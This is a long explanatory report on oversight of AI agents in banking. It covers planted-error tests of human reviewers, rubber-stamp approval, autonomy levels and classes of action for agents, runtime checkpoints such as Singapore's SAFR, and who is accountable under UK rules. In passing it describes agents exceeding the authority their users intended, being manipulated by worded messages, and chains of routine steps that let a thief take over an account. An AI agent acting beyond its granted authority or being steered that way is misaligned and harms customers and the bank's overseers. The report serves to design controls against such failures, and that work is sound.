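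A low override rate may simply mean that the model is good. If the model is wrong once in 200 files, a perfect reviewer who reads 250 files a month would override only one or two recommendations, and in some months none. A higher rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful, since an officer can reject every fiftieth file to seem careful.

The bank learns more by checking whether the overrides were right. In the earlier example, officers who catch half the wrong recommendations make about 115 overrides a month, and about two-thirds of them are correct. Officers who catch a tenth make about 55, and about a quarter are correct. A senior officer can reread 100 overrides in 20 hours and learn how often her colleagues reverse a correct recommendation. She won't learn how many wrong recommendations they approved, because those files aren't among the overrides.

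### Planting errors

A bank can measure the catch rate directly by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones and counting how many the officers notice. Hsu and colleagues call this habituation testing. The planted recommendations are materially wrong but harmless, because the system blocks them before they take effect.

The bank in this example could make test files from closed applications, with the names and identifying details changed. The files should include recommendations both to approve and to refuse. The planted errors should resemble mistakes the model has made, such as reading weekly pay as monthly pay or counting a loan that the applicant has repaid. If they are too obvious, the catch rate will overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. The system must also prevent test files from triggering letters or payments, or reaching a credit agency.

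The bank should tell officers that it plants errors, but not when. Keeping the practice secret would damage trust once someone found out. Announcing it may make officers more attentive, which is welcome, but the test would then partly measure its own effect on their behaviour.

Suppose the bank plants 60 errors over three months, and officers catch 30. The catch rate is 50%, but with only 60 tests the true rate could plausibly be between about 38% and 62%. The table compares this and two other results with the break-even rate of 27%.

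| Errors caught out of 60 | Catch rate | 95% interval | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 38% to 62% | Review removes more errors than it adds |
| 15 | 25% | 16% to 37% | The bank can't tell yet and should plant more |
| 6 | 10% | 5% to 20% | Review adds more errors than it removes |

Sixty planted files take 12 hours of officers' time, plus the work of preparing them. The bank would need about four times as many files to halve the width of the interval. It should also not rank officers by their results. An officer who catches five out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from 24% to 76%, so a colleague who catches seven may be no better.

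The bank should also report the results by type of error. A detection rate of 50% could mean that officers catch every missing payslip but never notice misread income. Closer attention won't help them notice misread income if the file doesn't contain the payslips needed to check the figure.

Planted tests matter even more for money-laundering alerts. So few of these alerts warrant a report that an analyst can go days without seeing one that does, and she may come to assume that the recommended closure is always right. Ten planted cases a month would give her some practice and let the bank measure how often she catches a wrong recommendation, which is hard to measure from real alerts.

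### Classing a review by how it really operates

When a bank finds from its records and tests that officers approve everything, it has to decide what its review tier now counts as. Mike Hsu and colleagues propose a rule for AI agents in a working draft of September 2026. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC, the American bank supervisor, and the non-profit MLCommons sponsors the project.

In this framework, an agent's level of autonomy depends on what actually happens, regardless of the software's settings. An agent belongs at the level where a person approves every material action only if the approval log shows that people take time over proposals and sometimes edit or reject them. If the log shows that people consistently accept proposals by reflex, the agent moves up to the next level, where it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. For example, a bank may require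 approval for every payment, but if employees press the button without looking, the payments are largely automatic.

Without the rule, a bank can call a system low-risk because a person approves each action, and keep calling it that for years after people have stopped reading what they approve. A bank that applied the rule to its loan decisions would also learn early that it might fail the legal test of meaningful involvement, which depends on similar facts.

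One objection is that the rule might penalise an agent for its accuracy, because people will rarely edit or reject recommendations that are almost always right. Hsu and colleagues partly answer this by adding planted errors and samples of review quality to the evidence. The planted errors should count most, because they show whether people would notice a mistake. A second objection is that firms can stage the evidence, since staff can wait before clicking or change a comma. Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the evidence has to come from the firm's own logs, even when an independent assessor checks the rest. An outside assessor could make staging harder by choosing the planted errors.

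Moving a decision to another tier doesn't make it safe there. Suppose the invented bank finds that its officers catch only 10% of wrong refusals. The bank put refusals in the review tier of its register because no automatic control finds those mistakes, so it can't just relabel them as automated. It has to fix the review, perhaps by giving officers fewer files and better information, and have a second team reread recent refusals in the meantime.

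For other decisions, removing the reviewer may be the better choice. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent with no human approval but a well-tested way of stopping safely can be less dangerous than one that depends on an inattentive person. If staff approve every small insurance payment without reading it, the insurer could drop the approval step and spend that time setting limits, making random checks and rehearsing the use of the kill switch.

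## Decisions a named person makes

An insurer can safely stop approving small payments by hand if it has good limits and checks. A bank can't do the same with a £40 million loan, where one mistake costs too much and the system lacks many of the facts. Such loans belong in the human-decided tier, in which a named person makes the decision and AI at most gathers facts or drafts documents. The invented bank puts six kinds of decision there:

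- large or unusual loans to companies
- reports to the authorities about suspected money laundering
- closing a customer's account
- arrangements for customers in hardship
- exceptions to the bank's own policies
- approving an AI system before launch

### Which reasons hold up

**Missing data** is the best reason to have a person decide the company loan, since a banker can ask about things like the builder's order book. This reason holds only if the person can get the missing facts, which a committee won't do if it reads the same papers the model was given and calls nobody.

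**Conflicting values** matter most in hardship cases. Suppose a borrower with cancer owes £7,000. The bank wants its money, she needs to heat her house, and other borrowers indirectly pay for whatever the bank writes off. Data can't settle how much each of these should count. When a conflict recurs in the same form, such as how many months of reduced payments to offer after a redundancy, the bank can settle it once in a written policy, which a system would apply more evenly than 20 officers using their own judgment. A person adds more when the relevant facts differ every time.

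**Legal effect** alone is a fairly weak reason to require a named person to make a decision. An automatically approved £5,000 loan is a binding contract, but few people think an officer must sign it for that reason. The argument is much stronger when the law attaches a duty to what a particular person knows or believes, as it does with suspected money laundering.

**Customers differ in how much they want to deal with a person.** A widow settling her husband's affairs may want to talk to someone by phone, while a man with gambling debts may prefer to fill in a form. Wanting to talk to a person is also different from wanting a person to make the decision. The bank can offer a conversation in every tier, and the law often gives customers a right to human review after an automated decision.

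Finally, managers are right to say they need **someone to hold to account**, but that person needn't make the decision. The head of fraud can answer for a million card payments she never saw, provided she controls how the system handles them.

| Decision | Best reason for a person | What AI can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Large company loan | Important facts are outside the records, and there are few past cases to learn from | Accounts, industry figures, a draft credit paper |
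| Suspicious-activity report | The law depends on a person's knowledge or suspicion | A timeline of transactions, a draft report |
| Account closure | The customer may lose access to wages and may have an explanation | Account history, earlier warnings |
| Hardship | Aims conflict, and the personal facts differ each time | A household budget, the options that policy allows |
| Exception to policy | The policy's authors didn't foresee the case | Similar exceptions from the past |
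| Approval of an AI system | One signature covers thousands of later decisions, and the system can't vouch for itself | Test results, known failures |

The bank should also check for exceptions that keep recurring, because they are a sign of a bad policy. If officers grant 40 a year to nurses with two part-time jobs, the bank should rewrite the rule. British rules for contracts made since 28 April 2026 generally require 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before an account is closed, with exceptions for suspected crime. Whoever closes the account must therefore understand the reason well enough to explain it.

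### Reporting a suspicion

Under Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank employee who knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is laundering money must tell the bank's nominated officer as soon as practicable. The officer considers the information and, if it leads them to know or suspect money laundering, reports it to the National Crime Agency. Either can go to prison for up to five years for failing to report.

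The Court of Appeal held in *R v Da Silva* (2006) that to suspect something is to think there is a possibility, more than fanciful, that it is true. Only a person can suspect in this sense, so a monitoring score does not amount to suspicion at any cut-off. The score can still be evidence, which means better software can increase what staff are accountable for. If the system flags a run of cash deposits and an analyst closes the alert without reviewing it, a prosecutor could argue that she had reasonable grounds for suspicion even though she suspected nothing.

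The bank risks prosecution if it carries out a suspicious payment without the agency's consent. It may have to wait seven working days for an answer to its request, and at least another 31 days if the agency refuses. Telling the customer about the report can also be a crime.

A named officer is an imperfect safeguard. An officer who risks prison for failing to file a report, but very little for filing an unnecessary one, will tend to file when in doubt, which leaves investigators with more weak reports to read. American law instead puts the duty to file on the bank, which normally has 30 days after detecting the facts that call for a report.

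Under either law, AI can assemble the transactions and draft a description of them. Hsu and colleagues grade AI agents' actions by how easily a firm can undo them. They class drafting for a person as fully reversible, and filing a suspicious-activity report as irreversible with legal effect. An agent can therefore draft the report but should not be able to file it.

### Choosing, answering and being liable

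People use "responsible" in three senses. It can mean making the decision. It can mean answering for the decision inside the firm, which involves explaining it to the board, putting it right and perhaps losing a bonus. It can also mean legal liability, where a person or company has to pay compensation or a fine.

| Decision | Who makes the choice | Who answers inside the firm | Who is liable to the customer |
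|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment declined automatically | The system, using settings the fraud team chose | Head of fraud | The bank |
| Small loan refused after review | The loan officer | Head of personal lending | The bank |
| £40 million company loan | The committee, whose chair signs | Head of corporate lending | The bank |

The last column is the same in every tier. The FCA has consistently said that firms can't outsource responsibility to algorithms, technology vendors or language models, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). TLT's *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026) says the Consumer Duty, the FCA's requirement that firms deliver good outcomes for retail customers, applies equally to automated and human decisions. A contract with the model's supplier may let the bank recover some of its losses, but the bank still has to compensate the customer.

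Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. In 2024, the airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars. The ruling does not bind banks, but a financial regulator is unlikely to be more lenient.

### Senior managers and reasonable steps

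Britain adds personal liability for the people at the top. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. Regulators approve each senior manager, and each one has a written statement of responsibilities. The FCA or the PRA can penalise a senior manager under the regime's "duty of responsibility" if three conditions hold:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
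2. The manager was responsible for the part of the business in which this happened.
3. The manager didn't take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

The regulator has to prove all three, so a wrong automated decision doesn't by itself make anyone personally liable. Whether a manager took reasonable steps depends on what she knew or should have known at the time, what she had the power to do, and whether she delegated to competent people and kept checking their work.

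Suppose a change in a supplier's payroll data leads the invented bank's model to overstate incomes, and over a weekend the system approves 200 loans that people can't afford. The senior manager for lending has a good defence if she had set an alarm on the approval rate, put someone on duty with the power to stop the system, and read the latest test results, but a poor one if an auditor had told her in March that the alarm wasn't connected.

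Trusting a supplier isn't enough, as a case at the British bank TSB shows. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised the company running the new system, and had not obtained enough assurance that the company was ready. A manager who accepts a vendor's word that a credit model works would be in a similar position.

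It is less clear which senior manager answers for an AI system. The regulators told Parliament's Treasury Committee that they saw no need for a dedicated AI role, according to Addleshaw Goddard, which expects attention in many firms to fall on the chief operations function (SMF24). But an operations chief usually doesn't set lending policy. At the invented bank, the operations chief could answer for whether the system runs as designed, the senior manager for lending could answer for its cut-offs and their effect on customers, and the chief risk officer could answer for independent testing. The bank should write this division down, or each may assume that another is watching. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA will expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees its models day to day and who has ultimate accountability.

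### What Parliament and the FCA said in 2026

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on accountability and the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*. Firms that responded to an earlier consultation had said the existing regime was sufficient for AI risks, as the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) records, though they had an interest in avoiding new rules.

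The FCA chose to share examples rather than write new rules. In March it promised to share cases of good and poor practice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned on AI in retail finance, left the senior managers regime unchanged in July, though A&O Shearman expects clarification of how the regime applies to autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*). Legal 500 reports that on 13 October the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Committee his priority was to make full use of existing powers.

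The FCA released the promised publication on 19 October, with 20 short case studies. According to National Law Review, the FCA expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and mitigate AI risks in their own areas, and to seek expertise when needed. The FCA had found firms that launched AI tools before arranging their governance. When risks emerged, staff had no clear route for raising them or challenging decisions.

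This is useful, but it creates no new regulatory expectations, so a senior manager still has to judge for herself how much testing is enough, which is what the Committee had asked about.

Reporting may become a more immediate source of personal risk. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said on the same day that the rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. Changes to the senior managers regime in 2026 also tightened the position on notifications, so that a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm notifies the FCA as required could breach the conduct rules, according to Travers Smith's *Reform Of The SMCR*. Together, these changes could make a manager answerable for an unreported AI failure even if she handled it well.

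Singapore relies on guidance instead. MAS's Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct, in effect since September 2021, ask firms to identify the senior managers who run core functions and hold them responsible for the staff and business under them. The guidelines carry no penalty of their own, like MAS's AI guidelines, but MAS can ban individuals from the industry under other laws. A bank operating in Britain and Singapore can use one list of accountable people, but a senior manager in Britain has more reason to keep her own evidence of what she checked.

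### Agents that draft the credit paper

At DBS, Singapore's largest bank, people still make corporate lending decisions, but AI agents now do much of the preparation. A credit memo, which sets out the case for lending to a company, has traditionally taken a relationship manager days to write because it requires reading a 120-page annual report, a sustainability report of similar length, the client's financial statements and industry research.

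DBS chief executive Tan Su Shan told The Business Times, in an interview the bank republished on its website, that as many as 70 agents now produce a draft, which the credit manager reviews before making the final decision. In Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own*, Nimish Panchmatia, the bank's chief data and transformation officer, said the draft isn't ready for approval, so the relationship manager next questions the system through a chat window, asking it to justify its conclusions and produce evidence. He said the bank won't let the agents act unchecked because tools for controlling agents are improving much more slowly than the agents.

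In August 2026, DBS announced that it was extending the system from a pilot of 150 employees to about 1,500 relationship and credit risk managers. Credit memos and related work take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, and the bank wants to cut that by at least 30%, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*. Meeting the target would free up to 12% of the manager's time, or nearly five hours in a 40-hour week. All these accounts come from the bank, and none includes evidence on whether the resulting loans are better or worse.

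The arrangement is also hard to place in a single tier. The Business Times lists recommending a loan's size among the tasks agents can now do. If the draft proposes an amount and the credit manager approves or changes it, she is reviewing a recommendation. To keep the decision fully human, the bank would have to limit the agents to collecting and summarising the facts.

### How a draft can settle the decision

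A draft can influence its reader even if it makes no recommendation. It includes only a few dozen facts from several hundred pages, and the committee is unlikely to discuss a lawsuit that the draft leaves out. Accepting the draft is also easier than rejecting it, which may mean days of rewriting. The banker who used to write the memo learned the company's weaknesses by writing it, and she may not learn them by reading a clean summary.

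Seeing a proposed number can influence a person's own estimate. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) gave estate agents different asking prices for the same house before taking them to see it. Agents given a higher price valued the house more highly, though few named the asking price as a main influence. A credit manager who reads a proposed figure of £40 million before looking at the accounts may be no better at ignoring it.

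Writing with AI can also shift the writer's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant that favoured one side, and both their text and their answers in a later survey leaned towards that side. The participants were members of the public writing about a general topic, so the effect on experienced lenders could be smaller.

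The invented bank can protect its committee cheaply because it sees only five large loans a month. For each loan, two members could read the accounts for an hour and write down their main worry and a rough limit before opening the draft. This would take ten hours a month and cost about £1,000. The draft should leave the amount blank, link every figure to its source page and list the documents the system couldn't find.

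AI can also write a separate paper listing objections to the loan, such as the builder's reliance on one customer for half of its sales. This gives the members something to investigate. But they may treat the list as complete, so the chair should ask for one objection that isn't on it.

### Three approvals at Citibank

On 11 August 2020 Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It sent them nearly $900 million, almost all of it the bank's own money. No AI was involved, and three people had approved the payment. The judgment in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021) describes how it happened:

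1. Some lenders were moving to a new loan. To process this, staff entered the whole Revlon loan in the software as if the company were repaying it, and planned to divert the principal to an internal account.
2. Diverting the principal required entries in three fields. A contractor filled in only one.
3. A second contractor checked the entry and thought it was correct.
4. A Citibank manager gave the final approval, noting that the principal was going to the internal account.

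An on-screen warning showed that money would leave the bank but did not show the amount. Staff had no reason to find this odd, since the interest was supposed to leave. They discovered the mistake the next day. Lenders holding about $500 million refused to return it, and an appeals court did not rule in Citibank's favour until September 2022.

All three approvers at Citibank believed that one field was enough, so the second and third approvals repeated the first person's mistake. If approvers' errors are independent and each person misses one error in ten, all three will miss the same error only once in a thousand cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). A check from a different starting point, such as comparing the total leaving the bank with the interest due that day, would have worked better.

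If every member of a credit committee relies on the same AI draft, and that draft omits a lawsuit, approval by five members is little better than approval by one. At least one member should work from the original documents.

### Blame without control

Putting a name on a decision can also be unfair to the person named. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term **moral crumple zone** for cases in which people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The operator takes the blame and so protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot had disconnected, leaving the crew to fly with unreliable speed readings, but much of the blame fell on the pilots.

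Ben Wagner argues in *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) that organisations sometimes add a person to an almost fully automated process mainly as a rubber stamp. That person is liable for the outcome but doesn't have enough time, information or authority to change it. Wagner's examples are self-driving cars, checks on airline passengers and social media moderation. A credit manager who has 20 minutes to approve a memo assembled by 70 agents could easily become this kind of rubber stamp.

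Defenders of named accountability can reply that the British regime is aimed at people with power. It judges a senior manager by what she could reasonably have done, not by the outcome. The FCA takes a similar approach in its guidance on bullying and similar misconduct, which took effect in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *The New FCA Non-Financial Misconduct Rules*, the FCA would not expect to hold a manager responsible for failing to stop misconduct that she couldn't reasonably have known about or had no authority to act on. The guidance doesn't cover AI, but its reasoning applies well there. Managers who look away can still be held responsible for what they should have known.

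If nobody is accountable for a system, nobody has much reason to spend money on fixing it, and customers bear the cost of its errors.

These replies are convincing for senior managers but much less so for junior staff. A bank can dismiss a loan officer or a contractor without anyone applying the test of reasonable steps, and the person who typed the payment is easier to blame than whoever bought software with three confusing fields. Before the bank enters a name in its register, it should check that the person can see the underlying documents, has time to read them, and can refuse to sign without harming her career. If any of these conditions isn't met, the entry should name the manager who decided how much time and authority she would get.

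## Setting limits for AI agents that act

The invented bank can put a name beside a £40 million loan because the committee makes one decision at one meeting. An AI agent that handles a disputed card payment may take 20 steps in a minute, such as reading the account, writing a case note, messaging the customer and sending a refund. The bank's register has an entry for the refund but probably none for the steps before it.

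### Why one tier doesn't fit a whole task

It makes more sense for the bank to set a limit for each kind of action than to put the whole task in one tier. In the automated tier, the agent could move money before anyone checked. In the review tier, an employee would have to approve either every lookup or only the result, after the agent had already written to the customer.

Limits on single actions aren't enough, because steps that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. Suppose a thief writes to the bank in a customer's name. The agent updates the phone number on the account, sends a security code to the new number and refunds £40 to a new card. Each step would normally be routine, but together they give the thief control of the account.

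Dividing the work among several agents makes it harder to see what the system can do. Hsu and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent retrieves data, a second constructs a transaction and a third submits it, so the system can do something none of its agents could do alone. They propose recording this combined power and testing the system as a whole.

A working draft proposes a standard document, the Agent Reliability Profile, for each agent a firm runs. The Profile states how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls apply to it. Each part is a claim that a test could disprove. If the policy limits an agent to read-only access but its login also allows changes, the Profile has to record the conflict.

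### Five levels of autonomy

The draft grades an agent's independence from T0 to T4. The levels differ partly in the agent's role and partly in the **fallback**, meaning whoever or whatever takes over when the agent can't continue. Hsu and colleagues call these levels tiers, but they are not the three tiers of a bank's register. The last column below is an interpretation of how the two schemes match.

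| Level | What the agent does | Fallback | Example in the draft | Nearest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests but can't act | None needed, since a person does the task | Summarises an earnings call for an analyst | Human-decided |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each at a person's request | The person | Drafts an email that a manager edits and sends | Human-decided |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, but a person approves every material action | The person, throughout | Prepares a loan application and pauses before each change to a system | Review |
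| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or when it meets a defined hazard | The person, after a handover | Closes low-scoring trade-surveillance alerts and escalates certain others | Automated for cases it finishes, review or human-decided for the rest |
| T4 | Acts within limits that software enforces, with no approval at the time | The system, which moves to a tested safe state and notifies a person afterwards | Approves or declines card payments | Automated |

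T0 and T3 match the oversight tiers only loosely. A T0 tool that recommends refusing a loan belongs in the review tier, because a person reviews the recommendation. At T3, the tier depends on the case, and the agent helps decide which cases a person sees.

An agent gets the status U (unprofiled) if nobody has specified its limits or its fallback. The firm must then specify what is missing, suspend the agent or document that it accepts a high risk.

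An arrangement can match a level's description and still be unwise. In the T3 example, an agent closes trade-surveillance alerts. The invented bank wouldn't let an agent close money-laundering alerts the same way, because the bank would rarely learn which closures were wrong. Hsu and colleagues are equally cautious in their own money-laundering example, where they keep the agent at T2 and forbid it to close a case, file a report or contact the customer.

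The scale is also unproven. Hsu and colleagues circulated it for comment and list what they still need to find out, including how consistently different reviewers would grade the same agent and which patterns in approval logs indicate careful review. Their programme's modest first goal is for two institutions to be able to describe the same agent in the same words. A bank can use the scale's terms now, but a T2 label is not yet evidence that an agent is safe.

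### Twelve classes of action

The draft sorts actions mainly by how hard they are to undo.

| Class | Examples | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up transactions or a policy | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse | Score, simulate, reconcile | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Emails, memos, draft filings | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest an outcome, set priorities | Fully reversible |
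| A5 Write internally | Case notes, customer records | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case, merge program code | Partly reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, contact another firm | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, place a hold | Partly reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
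| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and increases other risks |
| A12 Delegate | Create another agent or give it credentials | Increases the agent's own reach |

An agent's autonomy and the actions it can take need separate grades because a highly autonomous agent may be able to do very little. Hsu and colleagues consider a fully autonomous read-only agent less risky, on the action scale alone, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They add that access to sensitive data can make even a read-only agent much riskier.

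A class can still be too broad for a bank. A5 covers both adding a case note and changing a customer's record. If a thief has a customer's phone number changed, the bank can restore the old one in seconds, but the thief may already have received a security code. The bank should split A5 and treat changes to contact details as strictly as payments.

Every Profile lists both permitted and prohibited classes of action. The most reliable way to enforce a prohibition is to give the agent no tool for the action. If the disputes agent has no connection to the wire-transfer system, it can't send a wire, no matter how cleverly a message to it is worded. A written instruction not to send wires works only if the agent follows it.

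### Where the agent may work

An agent that handles disputes well on personal cards may do badly on company cards, where the person complaining may not be the account holder. The draft borrows the term **operational design domain** from automated driving to describe the setting in which a firm has tested an agent: the use, the data, the customers, the country and the cost of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 possible uses in finance, and each needs its own description.

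The agent also has to detect when a case falls outside its domain. The invented bank might limit its disputes agent to personal cards issued in Britain and payments under £1,000. To test this limit, the bank could give the agent a dispute from a dead customer's executor and check that it stops. An agent that follows the normal procedure and writes to the dead customer has failed, even if its refund is correct.

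A Profile also expires. In both of the draft's worked examples, it lasts one month or until a material change to the model, the tools or the controls. In another example, a payments agent's supplier releases a new model version, and the bank suspends the Profile that day and tests the agent again. Retesting is inconvenient because suppliers update models often, but the old tests are weak evidence about a different model.

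### When software is the safer fallback

Hsu and colleagues' point that a tested safe stop can be better than an inattentive person bears on the choice between T4 and T3.

A person who watches a competent machine has little to do, so she becomes slow and disengaged. When the agent asks for help, she must notice the request, work out what has already happened and take control, perhaps while the agent's earlier actions are still taking effect. The draft cites research on automation since the 1980s, including studies of drivers who have to take over from automated cars. Because a T4 system doesn't rely on anyone being ready to take over, its designers have to decide beforehand how it will stop, limit the damage, save its records and reverse what it can.

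Suppose the invented bank's agent meets 100 cases a month in which it can't tell whether a thief is still using a card, and in 40 of them a thief is. At T3, the agent asks an employee. If staff overlook a fifth of the requests until the next day, eight thieves keep spending, and the bank loses £4,000 at £500 each. At T4, the agent blocks each of the 100 cards immediately and sends a notification. This needlessly inconveniences 60 customers and costs the bank £1,200, at £20 each in calls and lost goodwill. T3 would be cheaper if staff overlooked fewer than 6% of requests.

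The argument has three weaknesses. First, some tasks have no safe state. A trading agent that stops halfway through a pair of offsetting trades leaves the bank exposed to the market, and legal deadlines still apply while the system is paused. Second, a safe state helps only if the system detects that something is wrong. An agent that confidently misreads a dispute will neither stop at T4 nor ask for help at T3. Third, the evidence comes mostly from other kinds of automation, and the draft reports no trial comparing the two levels in a bank.

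A bank can test its handovers. Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring whether the agent asks at the right moments, how long a person takes to respond and then to gain real control, what information they receive, and what the agent does in the meantime.

### A checkpoint before each action

A Profile describes limits, but something else has to enforce them while the agent is running. On 3 July 2026 Singapore's MAS and a group of financial and technology firms published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which proposes a checkpoint between the agent and the systems it acts on. Fintech News Singapore describes how it handles an action:

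1. The agent proposes something, such as a £300 refund.
2. The checkpoint verifies which agent is asking and what authority it has, and compares the action with the institution's controls and risk thresholds.
3. A "disposition engine" chooses one of four outcomes. It lets the action proceed, rejects it, sends it to a person, or lets it proceed but flags it for monitoring.
4. An audit log records the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome, in a form that reveals later tampering.

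SAFR is a reference model for firms to adapt, so the bank still has to choose the amount at which a refund goes to a person for review. The bank can build the checkpoint either by having the agent produce a record before each proposed action or by having a gateway intercept the agent's calls to outside systems. A gateway suits an agent that the bank has bought and can't easily alter, though the gateway may receive less information about the reason for each action.

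Checking one action at a time wouldn't by itself stop the thief with the new phone number, or a customer who claims £25 twelve times. The rules also have to count what the agent has already done for that customer and block certain combinations, such as a refund soon after a change of contact details.

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the SAFR paper is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't anticipate future guidance. Any further MAS guidance on agents will come after the consultation that The Business Times reported for 2027.

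American firms have less guidance. Federal bank supervisors left agents out of SR 26-2, and Hsu and colleagues think this has created a vacuum in supervisory expectations. FINRA, which oversees brokers, discussed agents in its December 2025 annual oversight report, which did not create new rules. FINRA warned that an agent may act without human approval, exceed the authority its user intended, or reach a result by steps that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them.

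### Choosing when to ask a person

Singapore's technology regulator offers more detailed advice on when an agent should stop for approval. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published in January for organisations in every industry, suggests checkpoints for four situations:

- The stakes are high, as when an agent edits sensitive data or its action could create a legal liability.
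- The action is irreversible, such as deleting data permanently, sending a message or making a payment.
- The agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a database outside its normal work.
- The user has set a limit of their own, such as approving any purchase above a certain amount.

IMDA also recommends short requests instead of long logs or raw data. For a complicated task, the person may need to edit the agent's plan before the agent starts, because simply approving or rejecting it would be too crude. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. Otherwise, a junior employee who can't issue refunds could ask an agent to issue them.

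Even so, the framework acknowledges that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. It recommends training staff to recognise common failures, such as an agent citing an outdated policy, and auditing whether staff approvals remain effective. Automated alerts should cover the rest. For instance, repeated failed attempts to use a tool may mean that an agent is stuck or that someone is manipulating it.

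### A disputed card payment

The invented bank receives 2,000 card disputes a month. In one of them, a customer says she never made a £300 payment to an online shop. The table shows what the agent may do. The figures are illustrative.

| Step | Class | Limit | When a person takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the dispute, the account and past payments | A1 | This customer's records only, with no power to change them | Records are missing, or the file says the customer needs extra support |
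| Work out what probably happened | A2 | Must match one of the bank's listed types of dispute | The evidence conflicts or fits no type |
| Block the card | A8 | This card only, and the customer can unblock it in the app | The customer is abroad or has no other card |
| Add a case note | A5 | Can add notes but not edit or delete them, and can't change contact details | Monthly sample |
| Message the customer | A7 | Approved templates, sent to contact details at least 30 days old | Any message outside the templates |
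| Send a refund | A9 | £50 a dispute, £100 a customer in 90 days and £2,000 a day in total, always to the card that paid | Any refund above a limit |
| Claim the money from the shop's bank | A7, treated as A9 | Once per dispute, for no more than the disputed sum | With the refund, if that needs approval |
| Close the case | A6 | Only after a full refund | Every refusal or partial refund |

Assigning an action to a class takes judgement. The claim against the shop's bank is formally a message to another firm (A7), but it can lead to money leaving the shop's account. When an action fits two classes, the bank should apply the stricter one.

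In the £300 case, the agent finds that the customer has never used the shop before and that the order came from an unfamiliar device. It blocks the card, sends her a template message saying so, and prepares both the refund and the claim. An employee then gets a single request: "Refund £300 to the card ending 4417 and claim £300 from the shop's bank." The two facts appear underneath, with links to the records. The employee can approve the request, change it or reject it.

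The agent has no tools for regulatory reports (A10), permissions (A11) or creating other agents (A12). If it suspects that the customer is laundering money, it passes the file to an analyst and must not mention the suspicion in its messages.

These limits would have stopped the thief at three points. The agent can't change a phone number, can't message a number less than 30 days old and can't refund a new card. The customer who claims £25 twelve times would receive four refunds, and the fifth claim would go to an employee because it would exceed the £100 limit.

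The bank also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. British rules generally require it to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud. An unanswered request could therefore go to a duty manager at noon that day. Silence should never count as approval, and it shouldn't count as refusal either, because the customer would then wait for her money even though nobody had decided that she should.

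By the draft's definitions, this agent is at T4 when it completes a £30 refund alone within its limits, is at T2 when it waits for approval of the £300 refund, and behaves like a T3 agent when confusing evidence makes it ask for help. The task has no single level, so the bank's register should list these routes separately.

### How extra approvals can make errors more likely

If an employee had to approve every step that changes anything, six of the eight steps in the table above would need approval, producing about 12,000 requests a month. Two full-time employees, with 280 hours a month between them, would have 84 seconds for each request. Most requests would concern case notes and standard messages, and the employees would soon learn that the answer is nearly always yes.

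Suppose that, under the limits in the table, 500 disputes need approval for a larger refund, 200 end in refusal or a partial refund, and another 100 go to a person because something looks odd. The same two employees then have 800 requests and 21 minutes for each.

| | Approve every change | Approve only at the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a month | 12,000 | 800 |
| Time for each | 84 seconds | 21 minutes |
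| Harmful proposals among them | 40 | 30 |
| Assumed catch rate | 10% | 50% |
| Harmful proposals stopped | 4 | 15 |

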